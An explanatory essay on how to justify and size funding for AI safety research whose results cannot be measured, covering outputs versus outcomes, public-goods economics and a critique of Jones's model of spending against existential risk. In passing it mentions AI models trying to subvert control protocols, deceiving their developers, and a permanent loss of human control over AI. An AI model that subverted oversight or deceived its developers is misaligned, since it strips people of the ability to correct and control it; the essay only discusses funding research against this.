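# Funding safety research whose output cannot be measured: the public-goods and cost-effectiveness arguments

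## Why the results of some safety research cannot be measured

Safety research is the study of how to lower the chance of serious harm from a technology. In artificial intelligence, some researchers test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, or design safeguards that would hold even if a system worked against them. AI companies, governments and philanthropies pay for this work. The philanthropic funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave roughly $0.55 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of entries that are often best guesses and sometimes count the same money twice.

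Much of the funding for safety research goes towards preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the funder learns very little from that alone about whether the research helped. A hospital that tries a new drug can compare the recoveries of patients who got it with those of patients who did not. A funder of safety research can count papers, tests and trained people, but it wants to lower the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly.

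### Outputs and outcomes

People who evaluate development aid distinguish outputs from outcomes. INTRAC's *Outputs, Outcomes and Impact* (2015), a guide for aid organisations, uses the example of a well: digging it is an activity, and the finished well is an output. An outcome might be less disease among the villagers who drink from it. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines outputs as the products, capital goods and services that result from a project, and outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs. A team has more control over its outputs than over its outcomes. An OECD list of working definitions for public budgeting makes the same point about governments, which seldom have complete control over the effects of what they produce.

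It is easy to mistake an output for an outcome, even when the output is counted very well. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and its *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that the charity has raised $1.14 billion, funded 473.7 million nets and protected 852.7 million people. The number of people protected is exactly 1.8 times the number of nets, so it is an output multiplied by an assumption about how many people sleep under each net. The outcome is the malaria deaths prevented. Because malaria is common, researchers can measure that too, by handing out nets in some villages and not in others and comparing the death rates.

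The villages without nets show roughly what would have happened without the spending, which is called the counterfactual. AI safety funders rarely have such a comparison group. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), a post by the field's largest philanthropic funder (then called Open Philanthropy), lists successes from ten years of grants, including tests that government institutes have adopted, online courses that have trained over 4,500 people, and MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. These are outputs, or effects one step beyond outputs. Even the 80% figure doesn't show how many people the programme added to the field. If 50 of every 100 alumni would have found such jobs anyway, the programme added 30 people, not 80, but nobody can observe how many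 would have found those jobs without it.

### Putting costs beside results

Economists have two standard ways of judging whether money was well spent, and both need an outcome to work on.

Cost-benefit analysis compares a project's costs with the monetary value of its benefits. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. Removing a 1% chance of one death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. A safety device that removes this risk is therefore worth buying at $60,000 but not at $150,000.

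Cost-effectiveness analysis compares how much good different projects do per dollar, without putting a price on a life. If one clinic prevents 200 deaths with $1 million and another prevents 50 with the same sum, they spend $5,000 and $20,000 per death prevented, so the first is four times as cost-effective. The comparison does not show whether either clinic is worth its cost, because that depends on the value placed on a life. If that value is $10 million, both clinics are worth their cost.

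In a post for prospective donors, Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants it believes to be "2-5x as cost-effective" as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Checking this ratio would require a unit of outcome, and the post doesn't give one. The estimate may still be a sound judgement by people who know the field well.

The $100,000 in Jones's example is an expected value: the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability (here 1% of $10 million plus 99% of nothing). A funder can use expected value to weigh an uncertain project before it starts, and may find it worth funding even if it will probably fail. For example, a project that costs $1 million and has a 2% chance of producing a method worth $100 million has an expected value of $2 million, twice its cost, even though 49 out of 50 such projects will produce nothing.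 A funder could check the 2% estimate after backing a thousand such projects, but not after backing only one.

For research that lowers the risk of a catastrophe, the expected benefit is

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*,

where *L* is the loss the catastrophe would cause, *p*₁ is its probability with the research and *p*₀ its probability without. Only one of the two histories ever takes place, and within it people see a catastrophe or no catastrophe. They never see *p*₁ itself, and *p*₀ belongs to the history that did not happen.

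### Five obstacles to measuring an outcome

When safety research succeeds, the result may be that nothing happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) can do things that could enable large-scale harm. If the tests lead a developer to fix a model before release and this prevents an attack, the outcome looks the same as if nobody had been planning one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year without a piece of research and 0.5% a year with it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% without the research and 95% with it, so ten such years would be only weak evidence that the research worked. It would take nearly 600 years without a catastrophe before that record was twenty times as likely with the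 research as without it.

Airlines can measure whether a warning system prevents crashes because they fly millions of flights, enough to establish an accident rate and see it fall. Some catastrophes could happen only once, so they have no such rate. One is a permanent loss of human control over AI systems far more capable than today's. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, works on protocols that should stay effective even if an AI model tries to subvert them. Researchers can run a protocol against present models many times and record how often the models get round it. They cannot repeat a permanent loss of control to see how often the protocol prevents it, so any probability given for that event is a judgement based on arguments and lesser incidents, and two careful people's estimates can differ tenfold.

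Delay is another obstacle to measurement. Coefficient Giving has also paid the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security to explore on-chip enforcement, which would build limits on the use of AI chips into the chips themselves. For that research to make the world safer, someone would have to produce a working design, a manufacturer would have to be willing to build it, the new chips would have to sell for some years before they made up most of those in use, and a government would have to be prepared to enforce the limits. Someone who reviewed the funding after three years would find reports and perhaps a prototype. Delay by itself only postpones the measurement, but a result that arrives after the last funding decision can't inform that decision. So much else also changes over a long wait that it gets harder to guess what would have happened without the funding.

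Credit for a research result is often impossible to divide. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, announced funding for four alignment projects that draw on game theory, statistics and physics, as its part in the Alignment Project, an international coalition of funders led by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces another $7.5 million for the same coalition. If one of the CIFAR projects yields a method that a company later builds into its models, the researchers, several funders and the company's engineers will all have contributed. Asking what would have happened without each of them can give odd answers. Suppose a project needs $200,000 and three funders offer $100,000 each. The project would go ahead if any one of them withdrew, so by this test none of them made a difference, even though there would be no project if all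 three withdrew. If the project needs $300,000, it depends on every funder, and each can truthfully claim credit for all of it. The OECD glossary has a looser term, contribution, for the part that one intervention plays in a result alongside others. The term describes these cases correctly, but it does not give a funder a share to enter in a cost-effectiveness ratio.

The remaining obstacle is that evaluators have to use proxy measures, which are things they can count in place of an outcome they cannot observe. One of the tests they run on new models before release to gauge biological risk is LAB-Bench, a set of questions on biology research whose development Coefficient Giving supported. They want to know how much a model would help somebody cause an epidemic, but they cannot run that experiment. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) concludes that researchers must use safe stand-in tasks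 for this reason, and warns that performance on such tasks does not always predict what people do with an AI system in real settings.

A proxy measure can also track the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on AI safety benchmarks (standard tests that give a model a score) across dozens of models, and found that many of the scores rose with the models' general ability and the computing power used to train them. A better score on such a benchmark may show only that the model is more capable, which could make it more dangerous. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term proxy–target divergence for cases where the score improves but the thing it represents, measured independently, does not clearly improve with it. When the outcome cannot be observed, there is no independent measurement, so a funder who relies on the proxy cannot directly detect the divergence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*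 proposes first checking whether a stand-in task predicts performance on similar but distinct tasks. This check is worth doing but is only a partial remedy, because performance on the dangerous task must still be inferred from performance on the safe ones.

### Degrees of measurability

Few projects face all five obstacles in full, and some face hardly any. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines Lab, August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One question on its list is whether further training can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems while barely improving its skill at attacking them. A researcher can train the model, test both skills and report the gap.

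The effect of repairing a known fault is even easier to measure. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to 30 of 100 disguised requests, and after a repair it does so for 3 of 100 new ones. The researcher can also give the new requests to the unrepaired model to see what would have happened without the repair. This comparison provides solid evidence that the repair changed the model's behavior, though it doesn't show whether fewer people come to harm.

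The value of Redwood's protocols can be only partly measured. Researchers can measure how well the protocols work against today's models, but they can only guess how far that performance carries over to much stronger models, and the guess will get better or worse as new models appear.

The results of theory about systems that nobody has built are the hardest to measure. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a programme of mathematical and experimental work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Of the grant, $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs, which are inputs rather than outputs. Resolution would dispute that theory is the hard case, since it argues that theoretical work has "more sources of ground truth" than work that raises a score on a test. The argument has some merit, because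 other mathematicians or a computer can check whether a proof is valid, and many benchmarks have no comparable check. But this checks only the output. The outcome depends on whether the theorem's assumptions fit the system that somebody eventually builds, and nobody can test that before the system exists. Resolution thinks superintelligence might arrive within a few years, but even then the test would come too late to guide the grant.

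### Whether to pay, how much, and for what

People who argue about funding safety research whose results cannot be measured often conflate three questions that need different arguments: whether anyone should fund it, how much they should spend, and which projects should get the money.

The public-goods argument concerns whether anyone should pay for safety research. A public good is something a person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be stopped from using. A published method for catching dangerous behaviour in AI models protects people who paid nothing towards it, so everyone has some reason to let others pay. AI companies have a further reason to hold back. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons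 that slowing down alone would not stop the race. If this is right, governments and philanthropies have grounds to pay for what the market neglects. This doesn't mean they should pay a lot, because even something as minor as a village firework display is a public good. The history of basic science, nuclear deterrence and asteroid surveys is also relevant, because it shows that societies have knowingly paid for results they could not measure.

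Expected value and cost-benefit analysis bear on how much to spend. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and the effect of spending, the best level of spending came out at slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending would not have reduced it. Much of this variation comes from *p*₀ − *p*₁, which the five obstacles prevent us from measuring.

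To choose projects, funders need cost-effectiveness comparisons where outcomes can be measured in some unit, and other criteria for judging the work and the people doing it where they can't. The case for spending a large amount on safety research overall does not justify any particular grant. Even if halving the risk of catastrophe were worth $300 billion a year, a benchmark that measured the wrong thing would be worth nothing. A series of wasted grants does not refute the case for funding the research either, but it is a reason to ask who has been choosing the grants.

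## The public-goods argument: why too little is paid for

A company that trains an AI model keeps the revenue from it, but a catastrophe caused by the model would also harm people who never bought anything from the company. The public-goods argument for funding safety research starts from this mismatch. It has three premises, and if the first two hold, safety findings are a public good:

1. Using a safety finding does not use it up.
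2. Whoever pays for the finding cannot easily stop others from benefiting.
3. Each possible payer compares the cost with its own gain and ignores what others gain.

If all three hold, people will spend less on the research than it is worth to everyone together. The argument doesn't depend on any particular view of AI and applies equally to street lights, defence and policing, the examples in the University of Pisa's lecture notes *Samuelson's rule for public goods* (2017).

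### How large the shortfall can be

Paul Samuelson gave the argument its mathematical form in 1954. His paper ran to two and a half pages and drew strong criticism, but *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) credits it with starting a large literature. A shopper keeps buying bread until the next loaf is worth no more to her than its price. Only her household eats the loaf, so nobody else's benefit matters. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit. The next unit is worth producing as long as the benefits to all its users, added together, exceed its cost. The best amount is therefore the one at which

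*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*,

where *MB*₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user (what the next unit is worth to that user), *n* is the number of users and *MC* is the marginal cost of the next unit.

Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models would cost $90 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of three developers. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $50 million, so none would. If all three split the cost, each would pay $30 million and gain $10 million. They should be able to agree to this, because each knows that the project fails if it drops out. The other two would have to pay $45 million each for something worth $40 million to them. Agreement is harder if the method is worth $50 million to each developer. Two could then pay $45 million each and still gain $5 million each, so each of the three has a reason to hold out and hope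 that the others pay.

If the method is still worth $40 million to each developer but also brings $1 billion of benefit to people outside the industry, its total value is $1.12 billion. The developers' own gains are unchanged. If the cost rose to $130 million, they would refuse to pay even as a group, because they would gain only $120 million between them. The world would forgo a net gain of $990 million. If there are 100 million outsiders, each would gain $10 on average and need to pay only $1.30 to cover the cost. But voluntary contributions would not raise $1.30 from every one of them, which is why economists usually propose taxes.

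Funders more often decide how much to spend than whether to buy a single result. In a simple example, once total spending has reached *G* million dollars, the next dollar is worth 40/*G* dollars to each developer. A developer that counts only its own gain stops at $40 million, where the next dollar returns one dollar. Three such developers also stop at a total of $40 million, because any further dollar would return less than a dollar to whoever pays it. Samuelson's condition, that their combined gain from the next dollar equals one dollar, is 120/*G* = 1, so the best total for the three is $120 million. If outsiders gain another 1,000/*G* dollars from the next dollar, the best total is $1.12 billion, or 28 times what the developers would spend if each counted only its own gain.

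The figure of 28 comes from an invented curve, but the pattern is general. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when contributors are identical, increasing the number of people who benefit leaves voluntary effort unchanged but raises the best amount of effort. When contributors differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the rest free-ride, benefiting without contributing.

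### Why research is hard to sell

Safety findings are information, which has awkward properties that street lights lack. Two economists connected with the RAND Corporation analyzed these properties around 1960, some years after Vannevar Bush argued for publicly funded science.

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) stressed that a sponsor cannot predict what basic research will be useful for. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur found that some birds that had survived a weak culture also survived a fresh one that should have killed them, and he changed course to find out why. A company profits from an unexpected discovery only if it happens to sell something the discovery improves. Nelson therefore expected companies with many different products to do more basic research than specialised ones. Much of the value also goes to later researchers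 who build on the result. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) points out that even applied discoveries spread to other firms, which can use them without sharing the cost.

Nelson also argued that the basic research companies already fund is evidence that society should spend more on it. A company spends on research until the next dollar would bring it only a dollar in return. If others gain from the research too, that next dollar must be worth more than a dollar to society. By the same reasoning, the safety research that AI developers already fund suggests that more would be worthwhile. Nelson did not consider the argument conclusive, because it assumes that public and private laboratories would do equally useful research at equal cost.

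*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why private companies would invest too little in research: it is risky, its sponsor can capture only part of its value, and the same information can serve any amount of production at no extra cost. Insurance would deal with the risk if it were available, but a laboratory insured against failure would have much less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, which Arrow considered an imperfect solution.

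The information is also difficult to sell. If a laboratory offers a developer a new way of detecting deception in AI models for $5 million, the developer can't judge whether the method is worth the price until it knows how the method works, and by then it no longer needs to buy it. Patents help somewhat, but Arrow thought that no law could give an inventor full control over information, because using it productively reveals part of it and staff take it with them when they change jobs. He gave the example of tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Anyone who tries related metals as a result is using the discovery and ought in principle to pay for it, but no workable patent system could collect the money.

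Even a perfect patent would create a problem, because copying a finding costs almost nothing. The most efficient price is therefore zero, but nobody profits from producing the finding at that price. If the owner charges more, some people who would have benefited go without. This is worse for safety research than for most inventions, because when a small developer decides that a safety method is too expensive, people who had no part in the decision bear some of the risk. Arrow concluded that the best allocation would require funding from governments or other nonprofit bodies, and he expected the shortfall to be greatest for basic research.

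### Discovering a method and getting everyone to use it

In the examples so far, all contributions add up to one total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods depend instead on the largest single contribution and others on the smallest. Varian illustrates the three cases with a city's walls. Total effort matters if a wall's strength depends on all the builders' combined work, the smallest effort matters if attackers will come over the lowest section, and the largest matters if there are several walls and only the highest counts. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, classifies cross-border public goods the same way, as single best efforts, aggregate efforts and weakest links.

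Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot good. Once one team has a proof or a technique that works, a second team that finds the same thing adds little. Hirshleifer calculated that voluntary funding falls further short for these goods than for ordinary public goods, because each payer has the strongest reason to leave the work to somebody else. In Varian's simpler model, which ignores income effects, the shortfall is the same for both. The comparison also changes when nobody knows which approach will work. If five teams try independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, so all five contribute something. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's cases as the extremes of a range, and discovery is probably near the best-shot end but not at it.

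Adopting a safety method is closer to a weakest-link good. If three companies guard their models well and a fourth lets thieves copy a dangerous one, the first three companies' precautions do little to protect the public. Companies are less tempted to free-ride, since one that does less also lowers its own protection. In Varian's model, identical contributors can reach the socially best level without outside help, but they can also get stuck at a lower level, or at zero, because nobody gains by doing more than the least careful contributor. When contributors differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, and the outcome tends to worsen as the group grows.

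In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), people who contributed in turn free-rode least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games, as theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer also note that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so the 28-fold shortfall above overstates how much individuals free-ride, though it may be closer for companies.

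These differences affect what funders should pay for. A research grant can produce a discovery, but getting safeguards adopted takes measures that reach the least careful developer, such as legal standards or help with costs. Research can contribute to adoption indirectly by making safety cheaper. In Varian's model, a contributor does more when its costs fall, so a method that halves the cost of a safeguard may lead the least careful developer to do more.

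In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the same classification to AI. They class advances in robustness and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as best-shot goods. They class basic safety capabilities and monitoring, wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, as weakest-link goods. They treat shared standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, like international action against ozone-depleting gases, because developers might otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

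The same paper separates the core public good, the safety of AI systems, from the tools for producing it. The tools need not be public goods themselves. Researchers, computing power and money are scarce, and an hour a researcher spends on one project is not available for another. The paper also warns that calling safety a global public good could weaken the accountability of the few companies and governments with most control over it. A leading developer can more easily leave safety to others if everyone is considered responsible for it.

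### Secret findings and profitable safety

Not every safety finding fits the public-goods argument. When a developer repairs a fault in its own model, its rivals may learn nothing they can apply to theirs. A developer can also keep a finding secret, which makes it what economists call a club good, because many could use it at once but the owner decides who may. Blomquist and colleagues expect governments to withhold safety tools too, to keep a technological lead, even where sharing them would make everyone safer.

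Patents can close off research too. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) admits that he was wrong in 1959 to assume that nobody could patent basic findings. He describes a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells. The patent also claimed any other antibody that binds to the same target, which in effect gave its holder rights over the target itself.

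Secrecy only partly weakens the second premise. A developer can stop its rivals from using a method, but it can't stop bystanders from being safer when the method prevents an attack, and it can't charge them for that safety. Bystanders receive most of the benefit in the earlier example, $1 billion out of $1.12 billion. Secrecy does change the remedy, however. If a developer is withholding a method it has already found, paying for more research may only duplicate the discovery. Paying the developer to publish, or requiring it to, would do more good.

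The third premise fails wherever safety is profitable. Customers don't want a model that leaks their files or gives harmful advice, so developers have commercial reasons to prevent both. A developer that would gain $100 million from the $90 million method would pay for it without help, so subsidies for this sort of work mostly save companies money. The premise is much stronger for research on disasters that no developer has yet had to pay for, and for findings that would help a developer's rivals as much as the developer itself.

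The law could also make companies take account of other people's losses. Varian shows that when total effort matters, the law can produce the best level of effort by making whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply pay a fine equal to the harm done to others. A developer that would owe $1 billion after a failure has good reason to pay for the $90 million method. This works for moderate harms but not for catastrophes. A company with assets of $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, whether it causes $20 billion of damage or $20 trillion, and there might be no court to sue in after a permanent loss of control over AI.

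Some payers do count other people's gains. Philanthropies exist to do so, and governments are supposed to do so for their own citizens. Blomquist and colleagues use Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that benefit enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of an asteroid certain to hit the Earth in 25 years. The incentive to deflect it would be so strong that somebody would pay. A review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* expresses less confidence that such goods would be provided, because leaders would still prefer that another country with the means bear the cost.

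Free-riding therefore explains less of the shortfall for large governments than for companies. On the invented curve above, a country that would receive a quarter of the world's benefit would spend a quarter of the best amount, even if it ignored the benefit to other countries. If it spends only a hundredth, free-riding cannot be the main reason. It may doubt that the risk is real, place little value on the future, or have given the issue little thought. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, blames competition between states and a lack of public interest, which leaves politicians with little to gain from working on safety. Such a government needs to be persuaded that the research is worth the money to its own citizens, which the public-goods argument can't do by itself.

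### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also helps people build more powerful systems, which may increase the risk the research was meant to reduce. For example, a technique that shows how a model reaches its answers could help researchers notice deception, but it could also help engineers improve the model. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think some work is fairly easy to separate from capabilities, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They think technical alignment, reliability and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too large or difficult for people to check directly) are much harder to separate.

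Samuelson's condition can account for this if the sum includes losses. Suppose the next $1 million of research reduces expected harm by $5 million but also brings forward a dangerous capability, which adds $3 million of expected harm. The net benefit is $2 million, more than the $1 million spent, so the research is still worth funding. If the capability adds $6 million of expected harm instead, the research is not worth funding, however public its findings are. Neither the harm prevented nor the harm added can be observed, so funders who agree about the economics may still disagree about the grant.

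Developers have a commercial reason to fund work that makes their models more capable, so the safety research most likely to attract private money is also the most likely to increase capabilities. Public and philanthropic money therefore usually makes more difference when it funds work with little commercial use. This is only a rule of thumb, because reliability research might prevent a great deal of harm even though it also improves the product, and some research with no commercial use has no other use either.

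### Public money and private money

When a government starts to fund research, companies may cut their own spending, an effect called crowding out. Varian's model gives an extreme case, in which public money adds research only once it exceeds what the developers would have spent voluntarily. If they would have spent $40 million between them and a government contributes $30 million, they cut their spending to $10 million and the total does not change. If the government contributes $100 million, they spend nothing and the total rises by only $60 million.

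The calculation assumes that a public dollar and a private dollar buy the same thing. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on government support for computing research, emphasises that exploratory public research can instead guide and complement companies' own applied work. A publicly funded test for deception, for example, might lead developers to spend more on fixing the deception it finds. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less if they expect to pay for safety research and then have to share the results. Public money is most likely to crowd out private spending when a grant pays for something a developer had already planned to do. Many such grants would fail the test in the Belfer Center's *Science Policy, Research Policy*, under which public money is appropriate when the public is the main intended beneficiary and the results will circulate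 widely, and those who benefit should normally pay otherwise.

Governments make mistakes too, so a market failure does not prove that a government would do better. Terence Kealey argues in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* that science would advance faster without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes his position partly to a selective reading of history. Charles Hitch, also of RAND, described a more specific weakness in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army Air Corps flew them before choosing a winner. By the early 1960s, the Air Force was choosing from drawings, usually at no risk to the companies. The companies tended to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to prefer the most optimistic proposals.

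Like the later Air Force, safety funders choose among proposals, and when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe they have no prototype to test. Prizes and other payments after the fact would reward results instead of promises, but only where somebody can recognise the result. Arrow also cited Hitch's view that governments are biased against risky projects and centralise too much. Both tendencies work against Arrow's recommendation to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in. These weaknesses are reasons to spread decisions among several funders. They would justify spending nothing only if public money did no good on balance.

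### From a shortfall to a budget

The premises hold well for safety research that protects the public, brings developers little profit and does little to make AI more capable. For such work, the argument firmly supports the conclusion that companies left to themselves will fund too little. Spending should therefore be higher than companies would choose, whether the right total is $50 million or $50 billion.

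In principle, a government should fund research until the next dollar does as much good there as it would elsewhere. Nobody can calculate this in advance, so Arrow thought the most anyone could hope for was to estimate future returns from past ones. He cited Zvi Griliches's study of hybrid corn as an encouraging example. Griliches could measure returns because farmers had already harvested the corn. Research to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record, so its returns cannot be estimated this way.

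Present spending is also a poor guide to how much should be spent. Fox guessed in March 2025 that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. He started from an estimate of $176 million for philanthropy, industry and academia, then added $100 million for government institutes and a generous margin for error. He proposed an international fund and calculated that 11 countries could increase the total almost tenfold by contributing 1% of their annual spending on research and development. A joint fund is a sensible answer to free-riding between countries, because each can make its payment conditional on the others'. But the present level, which Fox puts at less than 0.0004% of world output, is too little only if the research would reduce the risk enough to justify spending more. In the earlier example, cutting the outsiders' benefit from 1,000/*G* to 100/*G* lowers the best total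 from $1.12 billion to $220 million. To choose between such figures, a funder has to estimate how far the research would lower the risk of catastrophe and what that reduction is worth.

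## What a lower risk of catastrophe is worth

Governments put a price on small reductions in everyday dangers, such as car crashes and polluted air. Several economists and philosophers have applied the same price to reductions in the risk that AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war will kill most people.

### How governments price a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000 more pay. Together they can expect one extra death and receive $10 million in extra pay, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what the workers accept for a small risk, and doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

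Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to be safer, or look at what people already pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies mainly on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

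A programme that lowered every American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would save about 34,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, it would be worth $340 billion, or $1,000 per person. Jones's figure for removing a 1% risk is $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). People would be paying to keep the rest of their lives, and they could spread the cost over 20 years at about 6% of income a year. The $100,000 is an upper limit on the budget per person because it values removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it or none.

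### Jones's model

To get from the ceiling to a budget, Jones models a typical person who divides an income *y* between consumption, *c*, and mitigation, *x*, which is spending that lowers the risk of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of *T* years, and its probability is *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*,

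where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming *c* now, *V* is the satisfaction from the rest of life for someone who survives, and *β* discounts *V* because it comes later. At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar in either direction brings no gain. This gives the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*.

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the value of one more dollar of mitigation: the fall in risk it buys, multiplied by the value of the rest of life. If *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation, the condition can also take the form

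*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ*(*x*) × *βV*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*).

The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of life. Effectiveness, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He takes 1% as the size of the risk. For the value of life, he divides $10 million by average annual consumption of $56,000 and gets about 180. The product is

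0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

from which he concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

The fuller version needs a rule for how quickly extra spending loses its effect. In Jones's baseline case the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was still removable, and so on. The danger is ten years away, when someone who is 40 now will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life to about 120 years' consumption after discounting.

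With these numbers, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. The best level drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. For his 10 million simulations, Jones drew the uncertain numbers at random, for example a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. He repeated the simulations with some concern for future people, and again with risks of up to 10%.

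| Simulations by Jones | Average best spending (share of GDP) | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk up to 2%, no concern for future people | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk up to 2%, some concern for future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk up to 10%, no concern for future people | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar of mitigation is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Jones reduces this to a short test: spend nothing if

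*ξ* × *T* × *WTP* < 1.

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, and *WTP* (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all of it, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If money were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

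### An error in the units

The percentages in the baseline and the simulations appear to be much too high, because costs and benefits are in different units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but he applies the spending share to a ten-year period as if the whole period cost one year's income. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years comes to 1.58 years' income. In return, the typical person eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk. Jones values eliminating all of it at 0.6 of a year's income, so eliminating two-thirds is worth 0.4, about a quarter of what it costs.

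A simpler check is to compute the cost per life saved. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That works out to $85,000 per person, or $34 million per life saved, while the calculation values a life at $10 million. The first dollars spent reduce the risk by more than the average dollar, but they still cost about $25 million per life saved.

When both sides are measured in years of income, *T* drops out of the test for spending nothing, because more years of spending also cost more. The test becomes *ξ* × *WTP* < 1. The baseline values give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best budget under Jones's central assumptions is zero. It would also be zero in most of the simulations in the table's first row.

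Spending can still be justified after correcting this error, but only if the risk is higher. When the danger is ten years away, the error has the same effect as making the risk ten times too large. The 15.8% is therefore correct for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% for a risk of 5%. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, mitigation starts to be worth paying for at a risk of about 2.4%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates were not for a single decade, though, and Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey small changes in wording changed researchers' answers by an implausible amount.

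The short calculation needs the same correction. Its 1.8% of one year's consumption is the total for the whole period, not a yearly amount. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* restates the rule in dollars. Spending per person should equal the effectiveness of spending multiplied by $100,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01, this is $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for the United States, which is $34 billion a year over ten years. That is a small fraction of what Jones proposes but about 85 times Fox's upper guess of $400 million for yearly global spending on alignment.

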